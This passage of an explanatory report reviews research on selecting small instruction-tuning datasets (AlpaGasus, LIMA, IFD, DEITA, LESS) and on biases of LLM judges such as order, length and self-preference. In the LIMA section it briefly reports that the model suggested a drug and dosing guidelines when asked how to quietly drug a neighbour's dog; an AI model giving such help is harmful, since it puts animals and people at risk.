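As with Alpaca, the calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. The raters also did not see answers from the random baseline, so their votes support only the claim that the filtered set is better than the full one. The evidence that it is better than a random set of the same size comes only from GPT-4's judgments and the benchmarks.

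Two-fifths of the prompts ended in a tie, so the raters often saw no significant difference between the models. The group also compared AlpaGasus 13B with stronger models and reported that it had 90.1% of the "capacity" of text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher, and 78.4% of ChatGPT's. These figures appear to be ratios of scores given by GPT-4, like the one LMSYS published for Vicuna, and such ratios can make a gap in quality look small.

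### The benchmark scores

Chen and colleagues also ran four ability benchmarks: MMLU, HumanEval, BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and DROP (questions about a paragraph that require steps such as counting or adding). They conclude that AlpaGasus was better than Alpaca on three of the four.

| Model size | Training examples | MMLU | HumanEval | DROP | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | All 52,002 | 40.86 | 11.69 | 25.87 | 33.01 |
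| 7B | Filtered 9,229 | 38.78 | 12.20 | 26.03 | 33.76 |
| 7B | Random 9,229 | 36.93 | 11.59 | 25.88 | 31.89 |
| 13B | All 52,002 | 47.89 | 15.74 | 33.84 | 38.67 |
| 13B | Filtered 9,229 | 46.12 | 15.86 | 34.40 | 38.92 |
| 13B | Random 9,229 | 44.98 | 15.24 | 33.40 | 38.60 |

All the gains over the full-data model are less than one point. HumanEval has 164 problems, so solving one more raises the score by 0.61 points. The gains of 0.51 for the 7B model and 0.12 for the 13B model are both smaller than that. At each size, the filtered model solved one more problem than the random baseline. Differences this small are almost no evidence about programming ability.

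However, the Alpaca model trained on the full dataset beat AlpaGasus on MMLU, by 2.08 points at 7B and 1.77 at 13B. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 0.6 points. Both leads are therefore around three standard errors or more. This is the clearest difference between the two models in the table.

The random baseline helps explain the loss. At 7B, training on 9,229 random examples instead of the full set lowered the MMLU score by 3.93 points. Using the filter to choose the examples recovered 1.85 of those points. At 13B, it recovered 1.14 of 2.91. On this test, the filter selected better examples than random sampling did, but this gain did not make up for discarding more than 80% of the data. Evidently, either the rejected examples contained something useful or the model benefited from the longer training.

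The filtered model scored 0.15 to 1.87 points higher than the random baseline in all eight comparisons. The benchmark results are therefore stronger evidence that the filter helps than that a smaller dataset is better.

The Dolly results were similar at 7B, where the full-data model again led on MMLU, by 36.25 to 35.83. At 13B, the filtered model led on all four benchmarks. Its largest gain was on DROP, where it scored 34.24 and the full-data model scored 26.94. But the random subset scored 31.61, so most of the improvement came from training on less data, regardless of which examples were chosen. The full-data model may have overfitted. According to the appendix, the group trained the 13B Dolly models for 15 epochs, although the table of settings lists 5.

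### The missing coding examples

The filter scored each example separately, with no step to preserve the mix of topics. To see how this affected programming, Chen and colleagues searched the Alpaca data for mentions of Python, Java, C++ and C#. Of the 718 examples that named at least one of these languages, only 85 passed. The filter removed 88.16% of the coding examples, compared with 82.25% of the whole dataset.

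If the filter had kept coding examples at the average rate, about 127 would have survived. It removed about 42 more than that rate predicts, which is too many to be chance. Coding examples made up 1.4% of the original data and 0.9% of the filtered data. These figures are rough because a search for four language names misses requests involving other languages, such as SQL, and may count questions about pythons, the snakes.

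Chen and colleagues connect this loss to AlpaGasus's results on the WizardLM prompts, which cover 29 skills. The 7B version matched or beat Alpaca on 22 of them but did worse on seven, including code generation. They conclude that a training set should stay balanced across kinds of task.

That is sensible advice, but the evidence that the filter damaged coding is weak. The test set has only 18 code-generation prompts. AlpaGasus 7B won 3 of them, tied 5 and lost 10, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would happen by chance about 9% of the time. The 13B version, trained on the same filtered examples, won 7 and lost 3. Neither version scored lower than Alpaca on HumanEval. The 7B version also fell behind on reasoning, common sense, literature, art and philosophy, which a shortage of Python examples is unlikely to explain.

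If a filter scores examples one at a time and the rater tends to give one type of task lower scores, a strict threshold will remove most examples of that type, even when the model has no other examples to learn it from. The effect would be larger for a skill that starts with 20 examples than for one that starts with 700.

### Fewer examples, or fewer bad ones?

To test whether smaller training sets were better in themselves, Chen and colleagues trained models on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 examples from the 9,229 that had passed the filter. The model trained on all 9,229 did best on all four test sets. About 6,000 filtered examples were enough to match the original Alpaca.

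Among examples that had passed the filter, training on more of them produced a better model. This suggests that AlpaGasus improved because the filter removed bad examples, and that the small size of the remaining set was a side effect. Some of the gain from using more filtered examples may also have come from longer training. Each model trained for three epochs, so the one with 3,000 examples received only about 70 updates, a third as many as the one with 9,229.

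The run with the looser threshold complicates this explanation. Lowering the threshold to 4.0 removed only the 13,000 or so lowest-scoring examples, including the placeholders and the answers ChatGPT considered wrong. The model trained on the remaining 39,000 was about as good as the original Alpaca overall, beating it on only two of the four test sets, Koala and WizardLM, and was worse than AlpaGasus. If the lowest-scoring examples had been the main problem, removing them should have produced most of the improvement.

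Most of the improvement therefore appeared only when the group also removed the roughly 30,000 examples that had scored exactly 4.0. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that low-quality data is harmful. If so, "low-quality" must include answers like the one about banks, which ChatGPT called mostly accurate and informative. A model trained on thousands of such answers might learn to give adequate but unremarkable ones, which could explain why training only on the best examples produced a better model.

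Another possibility is that the filter and the judge rewarded the same qualities. ChatGPT marked down the 4.0 answers for lack of detail, and GPT-4's instructions listed level of detail among the qualities to score. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues later found that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 consistently rated models trained on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses above models trained on examples chosen by the AlpaGasus method.

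## How few examples are enough, and how are they chosen?

A thousand good examples can be enough to turn a large base model into an assistant whose answers people like, but skill in mathematics and programming keeps improving with far more data. In *LIMA*, published in May 2023, two months before AlpaGasus, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples to produce a model also called LIMA. They wanted to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a model's abilities come almost entirely from pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use.

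Assembling LIMA's examples took a great deal of human work. Later groups tried to replace this work with selection methods, which are rules that a program can apply to a large existing data pool.

### Where LIMA's examples came from

The group wanted varied requests, with answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant. They used six sources:

| Source | Examples | Average response, in tokens |
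|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 50 | 92 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, each on one subject. The group spread its sample across 174 of these sites so that programming, the most popular subject, would not dominate. They took highly rated questions and kept the top answer only if it scored at least 10. They also filtered out answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or mentioned other answers.

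For wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, the researchers drew a category and then an article within it, and used the title as the request. Jokes often get the most votes on Reddit, so they picked 150 creative-writing prompts and responses from there by hand. They also wrote 200 requests and answers themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The set includes 13 toxic or malicious requests, with answers that refuse at least part of the request and explain why.

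The dataset is larger in tokens than its number of examples suggests. It has about 750,000 tokens, roughly a sixth as many as the Alpaca data. Its responses average about 685 tokens, compared with 65 in Alpaca.

Training ran for up to 15 epochs, with 32 examples per update. As with InstructGPT, the loss on held-out examples did not show when to stop. It rose while ChatGPT's grades for the model's answers improved, so the researchers instead compared saved versions of the model on 50 extra prompts. They chose one from between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 160 to 310 updates.

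### How people rated LIMA

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. For each prompt, they chose the better answer or said that neither was significantly better. Zhou and colleagues give these figures for four of the models, as they stood in April 2023:

| Compared with | LIMA better or equal | Other model better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
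| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% | 35% |

The middle column counts every tie in LIMA's favour. Bard's answers won more often than LIMA's, for example, even though LIMA's were "better or equal" 58% of the time. LIMA did win more often than it lost against text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

The fifth model was a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca, which the group made by fine-tuning the same base model on the Alpaca data. People preferred LIMA's answers more often, although Alpaca had 52 times as many training examples. This is good evidence that a small dataset can beat a large one, but it does not isolate the effect of size, because the answers in the two datasets also differed in source, length and style.

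The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 25 excellent and 19 acceptable, and 6 failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 9 answers were excellent and 4 failed, so the model could handle some unfamiliar tasks. Both samples are small, and the test prompts were not fully independent of the training prompts. Separate groups of researchers wrote the two sets, but the groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions about what to ask.

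Adding a few examples of a missing kind made a large difference to LIMA in two cases. The model was weaker at extended conversation because all 1,000 of its training examples were single exchanges, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the group added 30 example dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. LIMA also often ignored requests for a particular structure, such as a marketing plan with five named parts, until the group added six examples with formatting requirements.

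LIMA was also weak on safety. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's dog to keep it quiet, LIMA suggested a drug and offered dosing guidelines.

Zhou and colleagues name two general limits. Writing and choosing such examples takes a lot of mental effort, which makes the method hard to scale up. LIMA was also less robust than commercial products, and an unlucky random sample while generating an answer or a deliberately difficult prompt could produce a poor response.

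### Was it diversity, quality or quantity?

To find out why so few examples worked, the group trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different datasets. They used at least 2,000 examples because training at this size was less stable with 1,000. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of each model's answers from 1 to 6.

- **Diversity:** A model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers scored significantly higher than one trained on wikiHow articles. Both sources have good answers, but every wikiHow request is a "how to" question.
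- **Quality:** Filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score about half a point higher than unfiltered ones.
- **Quantity:** Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16-fold did not improve the score.

The first two results have other possible explanations. The researchers acknowledge that Stack Exchange and wikiHow may differ in more than diversity. The quality filter removed all short answers, and ChatGPT's grading instructions reserved the higher grades for detailed ones, so part of the half-point gain may come from length. The quantity result applies to more data of the same kind, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from adding new kinds of request, such as the 30 dialogues.

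The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* now teaches this result as "The LIMA Principle", according to which 1,000 carefully curated examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. But LIMA's main experiment used a 65-billion-parameter model and measured success by people's preferences, and the same 1,000 examples have done much worse in other settings.

### The 1,000 longest answers

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, noticed that LIMA's examples were much longer than Alpaca's, so they kept only the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. This simple rule needs no human curators and no paid model to rate the data.

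They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on the examples with the longest responses. For comparison, they trained separate models on LIMA's dataset, the full Alpaca data and the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had rated highest. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 1,030 prompts. The model trained on the longest responses won 46.3% of its comparisons with the LIMA-trained model and lost 28.3%. It also beat the other two models and one trained on the full AlpaGasus set. PaLM 2 served as a second judge on the main comparisons, and its results were similar.

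The AlpaGasus filter would have rejected most of these 1,000 examples, because ChatGPT had typically rated them 3.5 out of 5. Training data can therefore be good without high ratings from ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long answers contain more information and are harder to memorise. The training loss did fall more slowly on the long examples than on random or short ones.

The choice of examples mattered less when the source dataset was better. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the model trained on the longest Alpaca responses won 72.1% of comparisons against one trained on 1,000 random Alpaca examples and lost 9.9%. When the examples came from data made by WizardLM's method, the model trained on the longest responses won 39.7% and lost 31.2%.

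An obvious objection is that models trained on long answers write long answers, and LLM judges tend to prefer those. The group checked this in several ways:

- They stopped the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models from ending an answer before the 150th token, which made their answers about as long. Both judges still preferred the model trained on long responses.
- With Mistral 7B, a French company's base model, they used prompts to bring answer lengths closer together. In one comparison, the model trained on long responses averaged 184 tokens and the Alpaca model 197, and the first still won.
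- They doubled the maximum answer length for their best LLaMA 2 7B model. Its answers became over a third longer on average, but its win rate on a standard test hardly changed, going from 7.88% to 7.83%.
- They asked people to compare the model with one trained on all of Alpaca and to ignore length. It won 71.0% of 425 judgments.

The first check is the weakest, since forcing a model to continue after it would have stopped may only add padding. The second avoids much of that problem, and the human study does not depend on an LLM judge. Together they are fairly strong evidence that length alone does not explain the advantage over Alpaca, although people can also find it hard to ignore length when told to.

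The advantage over LIMA is less certain because the human study did not include LIMA. With the larger LLaMA 2 13B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on LIMA's examples. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo. On this test, the 7B model trained on long responses had a win rate of 3.16%, and the one trained on LIMA's examples had 2.74%, a difference of about three prompts. The answers of the model trained on long responses were also a third longer.

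The group got a larger improvement by having ChatGPT criticise and rewrite the 1,000 long responses. Averaged over three base models, the resulting models won 59.9% of comparisons with LIMA-trained ones and lost 20.2%. But that result comes partly from better answers, so it is weaker evidence about how to choose examples from a fixed pool.

### Scoring examples by how much the instruction helps

AlpaGasus used an outside model to rate the examples. In *instruction-following difficulty* (IFD), the model that will learn from the data scores it instead. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, define the score of an instruction Q and its answer A as

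IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

L(A | Q) is the average loss on the answer's tokens when the model has read the instruction, as in ordinary fine-tuning. L(A) is the loss on the same tokens without the instruction. A low ratio means that the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict. Two invented examples show the difference:

| Instruction | Answer | L(A given Q) | L(A) | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
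| Give the opposite of "hot" | "Cold." | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Write a story about a lighthouse keeper | A 300-word story | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.90 |

The model gives "Cold" a low probability without the instruction and a very high one with it. It can already follow this instruction, so it has little to learn from the example. For the story, the instruction suggests a subject but leaves most of the wording open. The method keeps the story example and drops the "Cold" example.

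A ratio of 1 or more means that the instruction does not help the model predict the answer, as might happen if the answer to the lighthouse request were a soup recipe. Li and colleagues discard such pairs as mismatched. Dividing by L(A) also separates difficult instructions from answers that are hard to predict in themselves, such as unusual names. When the group selected examples by L(A | Q) alone, the resulting models did much worse than Alpaca.

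A base model may not follow instructions well enough to give useful scores. The group therefore sorted the pool into 100 clusters of similar instructions, took ten examples from each, and trained the model on these 1,000 examples for one epoch. They then used this model to score the whole pool, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the examples with the highest scores below 1.

They tested the method on the Alpaca data and on 70,000 examples from WizardLM. Their main claim is that GPT-4 judged models trained on 5% of the Alpaca data, about 2,600 examples, and 10% of the WizardLM data to be better than models trained on the full sets. In a human study with 100 prompts, the model trained on 5% of Alpaca won 49, tied 25 and lost 26. A lead that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The WizardLM model won 37, tied 32 and lost 31, which is compatible with no difference.

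As with AlpaGasus, the smaller training set lowered the MMLU score of the 7B model, from 41.73 to 36.51 with the Alpaca subset and from 37.75 to 33.08 with the WizardLM subset. With LLaMA 2 13B, however, the model trained on 5% of Alpaca scored slightly higher than the one trained on all of it.

High-scoring Alpaca examples are often requests for stories, essays, lists or explanations, while low-scoring ones are requests to edit a sentence or a word. Li and colleagues conclude that IFD finds tasks that need creativity and deep understanding. Length may also raise the score. In a long answer, the model can predict many tokens from earlier sentences in the answer, so the instruction makes less difference and the ratio stays close to 1. IFD may therefore select some of the same long answers as the length rule.

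The method is still in use. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes a translation dataset made from the top tenth of examples by IFD, which came to about 1.75 million examples.

### Combining quality, complexity and diversity

Choosing examples by a single score can fill a training set with near-copies of the same good example. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) presents DEITA, a method that scores examples for quality and complexity, then skips those too similar to ones it has already chosen.

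The group had found that ChatGPT gives many examples nearly the same score when it rates them one at a time, as it did for AlpaGasus, so they had it compare examples in sets. ChatGPT rewrote the instruction in each of 2,000 Alpaca examples five times to make it more complex, then ranked and scored all six versions together. The group did the same for quality by having ChatGPT improve the answers. They then trained two LLaMA 7B models to predict these scores, so that they could score a large pool without paying for ChatGPT to read it all.

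The combined score of an example x is

s(x) = q(x) × c(x)

where q is quality and c is complexity. Because the scores are multiplied, an example needs to do reasonably well on both. With invented scores, an excellent answer to a trivial question might get 6 × 1 = 6, and a good answer to a moderately complex one 4 × 4 = 16. For conversations with several turns, the method adds up the scores of the turns, which favours longer conversations.

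The program then works down the list from the highest score. It represents each example as a vector of numbers taken from inside a LLaMA model, and skips the example if its cosine similarity to the nearest one already chosen is 0.9 or more. (The paper calls this a distance, but the rule only makes sense for a similarity.) The program stops when the subset reaches the planned size.

Liu and colleagues selected 6,000 examples from a pool of about 300,000, which combined WizardLM data with conversations from ShareGPT and a similar collection. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, and on the original AlpacaEval, which measures the win rate against text-davinci-003. With LLaMA 13B as the base model, they report:

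| Training set | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 4.29 | 41.98% |
| AlpaGasus method | 6,000 | 5.61 | 71.21% |
| Random | 6,000 | 5.84 | 73.91% |
| DEITA | 6,000 | 6.46 | 77.08% |

"What Makes Good Data for Alignment?" reports that training on 3,000 examples selected for complexity, quality and diversity matched training on the full pool of 300,000 on MT-Bench. Scores rose as more selected examples were added, then fell. The paper takes this as a sign that even a good pool has a limited supply of useful data.

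The human evaluation was less decisive. Four researchers compared answers to 100 prompts, preferring DEITA's 34 times and the random baseline's 23 times, with 43 ties. Two equally good models would fairly often produce a gap this large by chance.

LIMA's low scores in this table show how much its success depended on the base model and the test. The base model here was a fifth the size of the original LIMA's, and every MT-Bench question has a follow-up, while LIMA's training set had no conversations. The random examples also came from a strong pool with many conversations, so the comparison is not a fair test of careful curation in general.

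### Matching examples to a target task

LIMA, IFD and DEITA are all meant to produce a good general assistant. For a developer who wants one particular skill, *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) estimates which training examples will help, using a few examples of the target task.

It relies on gradients. The gradient of the loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose one step uses the training example z, with learning rate η. To a first approximation, the loss on a target example t changes by

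−η × [g(t) · g(z)]

where g(t) and g(z) are the two gradients. The dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, this sum is positive, and training on z lowers the loss on t.

Two changes make the formula work for instruction data. The usual training algorithm, Adam, adjusts each step using earlier gradients, so LESS replaces g(z) with the step Adam would take, written u(z) here. Short answers also tend to have larger gradients, which would give them an unfair advantage. LESS therefore uses the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which ignores their size. The influence of z on t is

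Inf(z, t) = Σᵢ ηᵢ × cos(gᵢ(t), uᵢ(z))

with one term for each of four saved versions of the model. For a model with only two parameters, suppose the target's gradient is (3, 4). An example with the step (6, 8) points in exactly the same direction and has a cosine of 1. One with (4, −3) is at right angles and has a cosine of 0, so it should make almost no difference to the target.

To get the saved versions, the group first trained the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. If the target had several subtasks, they scored each example by its highest influence on any of them. The top-scoring 5% of examples became the training set.

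The pool had about 270,000 examples, including the later FLAN collection, Dolly and Open Assistant, so each subset had about 13,500. The targets were MMLU, BBH and TydiQA, a test of reading comprehension in nine languages. Xia and colleagues selected a separate subset for each one:

| Base model | Training set | MMLU | TydiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | Full pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
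| | Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| | LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | Full pool | 54.5 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| | Random 5% | 53.4 | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| | LESS 5% | 54.0 | 54.6 | 50.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Full pool | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |
| | Random 5% | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| | LESS 5% | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |

The main claim for LESS is that its selected 5% can often outperform the full pool. It did so in five of the nine comparisons, three of them with Mistral, and it beat a random 5% in all nine, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. However, training on the full pool produces one model for all three tests, while LESS produces a specialised model for each, so the developer gives up some generality in exchange for using less data.

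LESS seems to choose examples by more than similar wording. For a target question in Bengali about a passage, two simpler methods picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English example that also asked for an answer from a passage. But calculating the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 processor. In later tests in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026), random subsets often matched popular targeted methods as the subsets grew.

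### Enough for what?

Chat quality levels off with much less training data than some other skills do. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (2023), Dong, Yuan and colleagues trained LLaMA models of up to 33 billion parameters on separate datasets for chat, mathematics and programming. They used each full dataset and fractions of it down to 1/256.

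MT-Bench scores rose quickly up to about 1,500 ShareGPT conversations and only slowly after that. GSM8K scores kept rising with the amount of mathematics data at every model size. In programming, the 33B model gained a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor, but the smaller models' scores went up and down, perhaps because the training examples differed from the test problems.

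Part of the contrast may come from the tests. Once a model has learned the format, a judge can give its fluent, well-organised answers high grades and may not notice later improvements in content. In a mathematics test, however, every additional problem solved raises the score.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports steady gains on four kinds of task: mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Performance P followed a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples D:

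P ∝ D^(1/b)

With an invented b of 10, doubling the data would multiply the score by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. Going from 1,000 examples to 32,000 would multiply it by about 1.41. The formula can only describe a limited range, since no model can score above 100%, but it includes no threshold, at 1,000 examples or any other number, beyond which more data stops raising the score.

Recent work on harder tasks uses much larger sets, although some experiments have produced large gains in mathematics from about 1,000 long worked solutions. In *X-Coder* (2026), a model's score on competitive programming problems rose from 43.7% to 62.7% over four training sets of increasing size. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the success rate of an agent that fixes problems in software projects rose from 6.2% with no fine-tuning examples to 57.8% with up to 60,000, and the gains began to level off only after 48,000. *AceReason-Nemotron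 1.1* (2025) compares training sets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples for mathematics and programming.

Developers at this scale still select their data, but they keep far more of it. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which presents an open model for mathematics and web search, kept 1.31 million of about 2.27 million candidate reasoning examples after checking them for structure, answer quality and useful reasoning.

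## Do the comparisons measure ability, or style and length?

The comparisons measure which answers a judge prefers, and style and length account for part of that preference. A high win rate is fairly good evidence that people will like a model's answers, but weak evidence that the model knows more or reasons better. Most claims that a small dataset matches or beats a large one depend on such scores.

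### How a judge's choices become a score

Later comparisons followed the approach of two tools from Stanford. For one of them, AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues combined 252 prompts from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from the AI company Anthropic and 80 from Vicuna. They wanted the mixture to resemble what people had asked the Alpaca demo, and models' scores on the mixture correlated closely with their scores on 200 real requests from the demo. They used a pool of 13 combinations of model and prompt as the judge, to reproduce the disagreement among human raters.

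AlpacaEval, which grew out of AlpacaFarm, uses the same 805 instructions but a single GPT-4 judge. For each instruction, the judge sees the tested model's answer and a reference answer in random order and ranks them. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a pair of identical answers as 0.5. The win rate is the average of these scores. In the first version, text-davinci-003 wrote the reference answers. In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference model and the judge, and the scores use the probability of each preference instead of a plain win or loss.

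A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which reference answers were used. Alpaca 7B scored 39.2% against text-davinci-003 in AlpacaFarm and 26.5% against the same model in the first AlpacaEval, which used a different judge and longer reference answers. It scored 2.6% against GPT-4 Turbo.

To check the judge, the AlpacaEval developers used about 650 instructions with votes from four people each. GPT-4 matched the human majority 69.2% of the time. One person matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time, less often than GPT-4 because individual votes vary more. A rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2%, so agreement on single votes is an undemanding test. The same rule was poor at ranking whole models. Across nine models, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human one, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4's. (A correlation of 1 means identical rankings.)

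People and automated judges can still disagree when they compare a model trained on a small dataset with one trained on a larger one. In AlpacaFarm, people gave the model trained on 10,000 Alpaca examples a win rate of 44.3%, and the model trained on all 52,000 a win rate of 40.7%. The automated judges reversed the order, with 36.7% for the first model and 39.2% for the second. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both gaps are compatible with no difference between the models.

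### The order of the answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, took the 80 Vicuna questions and LMSYS's grading prompt and swapped the order of the answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3% of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8% when it came second, even though the prompt told GPT-4 not to let the order affect its judgment. With ChatGPT as the judge, the bias was much larger and favored the second answer. Vicuna won on 2.5% of the questions when its answer came first and on 82.5% when it came second.

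Order bias almost disappeared when one model was clearly better. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to Alpaca 13B on 92.5% of the questions, whichever answer came first. Order bias is therefore most likely to distort comparisons between models of similar quality, such as two versions of the same base model trained on different subsets of the same data. Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme case in which GPT-3.5 wrote both answers to each question. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of these pairs, and favoured the first answer on 30% and the second on 5%.

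Newer judges still differ in how often they favour the first answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured it on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17, which could be chance. But both judges showed a significant order effect on 24 of the 29 individual questions, so a balanced total can hide a bias toward the first answer on some questions and the second on others.

Order bias is the easiest bias to control. AlpacaEval randomises the order of the answers, which removes any systematic advantage but leaves some noise. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge AlpaGasus's answers in both orders, so order bias cannot explain their result. Even with the orders swapped, GPT-4 is a worse judge than a person. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation before scoring and averaged the scores over both orders, its agreement with the majority of three human raters rose from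 52.7% to 62.5%. The individual raters averaged 71.7%, but that figure is somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote counted towards the majority.

### Length, lists and tone

Length is a more serious problem for the small-data studies because it tends to favour the model trained on less data. LIMA's training answers are about ten times as long as Alpaca's. The longest-answer rule selects for length by design, and IFD probably does so indirectly. ChatGPT, which AlpaGasus used as its filter, often marked answers down for lack of detail. A model trained on such data may write longer answers than its rival and win partly for that reason.

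In AlpacaFarm, people preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the automated judges 64%. When only one answer contained a list, people preferred that answer 69% of the time and the judges 63%. These percentages do not measure bias directly, because a longer or better organised answer may be more useful.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of adding length without content. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only 2. A strong judge can recognise crude repetition but can still be swayed by fluent elaboration. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), wordier versions of the same answer also swayed judges that handle images, even more than changes of order did.

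There is less evidence on tone. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a preference for a confident tone, even in wrong answers, among the known biases of LLM judges, but says only that its size varies. If that preference is common, fine-tuning could raise a model's win rate by teaching it to sound authoritative. This possibility matters most for models that imitate a stronger one.

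The small-data studies varied in how they handled length. The study of the 1,000 longest answers included several checks on it. AlpaGasus's main results are counts of wins and losses, and DEITA's AlpacaEval scores are win rates, both without adjusting for length. Both papers date from 2023, before AlpacaEval had a length correction. Separating the effects of lists and tone from those of content would require a different experiment that presents the same facts in different styles.

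### Judges that share a family with the teacher

A judge may also favour text from its own model family. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers had too little data to tell whether the bias was real.

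A related problem is that a model fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers may write like GPT-4. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned base models on each set of answers. The teachers then served as judges.

The group's measure compares two judges' verdicts on the same model. Suppose GPT-4o gives the model trained on its answers a win rate of 60%, and Gemini gives that model 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two teachers in a pair. Averaged over two benchmarks, the scores were:

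| Pair of teachers and judges | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in two pairs and close to zero in the third, so no single correction would fit every comparison. It grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data and was largest in the smallest models the group tested.

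A GPT-4 judge might favour Vicuna, which learned from ChatGPT's answers, or Alpaca-GPT4, which learned from GPT-4's, over a model with a different teacher. This is less of a concern when comparing AlpaGasus with Alpaca, because both learned from text-davinci-003. However, one OpenAI model selected the AlpaGasus data and another judged the result. Chen and colleagues' run with Claude 2 as the rater helps address this overlap, because the resulting model also beat a random baseline. The study of the longest answers used PaLM 2 as a second judge, which guards against a preference specific to OpenAI's models.

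### Correcting the win rate for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the reference answers. They fit a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's preferences:

P(win) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d/s) + I)

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. M is the model's general advantage over the reference model, and I adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction. In the middle term, d is the tested answer's length minus the reference answer's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference for this model. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a tenth extra paragraph has less effect than the first.

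The length-controlled win rate is the average of the fitted formula's predicted probabilities over all the instructions, with d set to zero to remove the length term.

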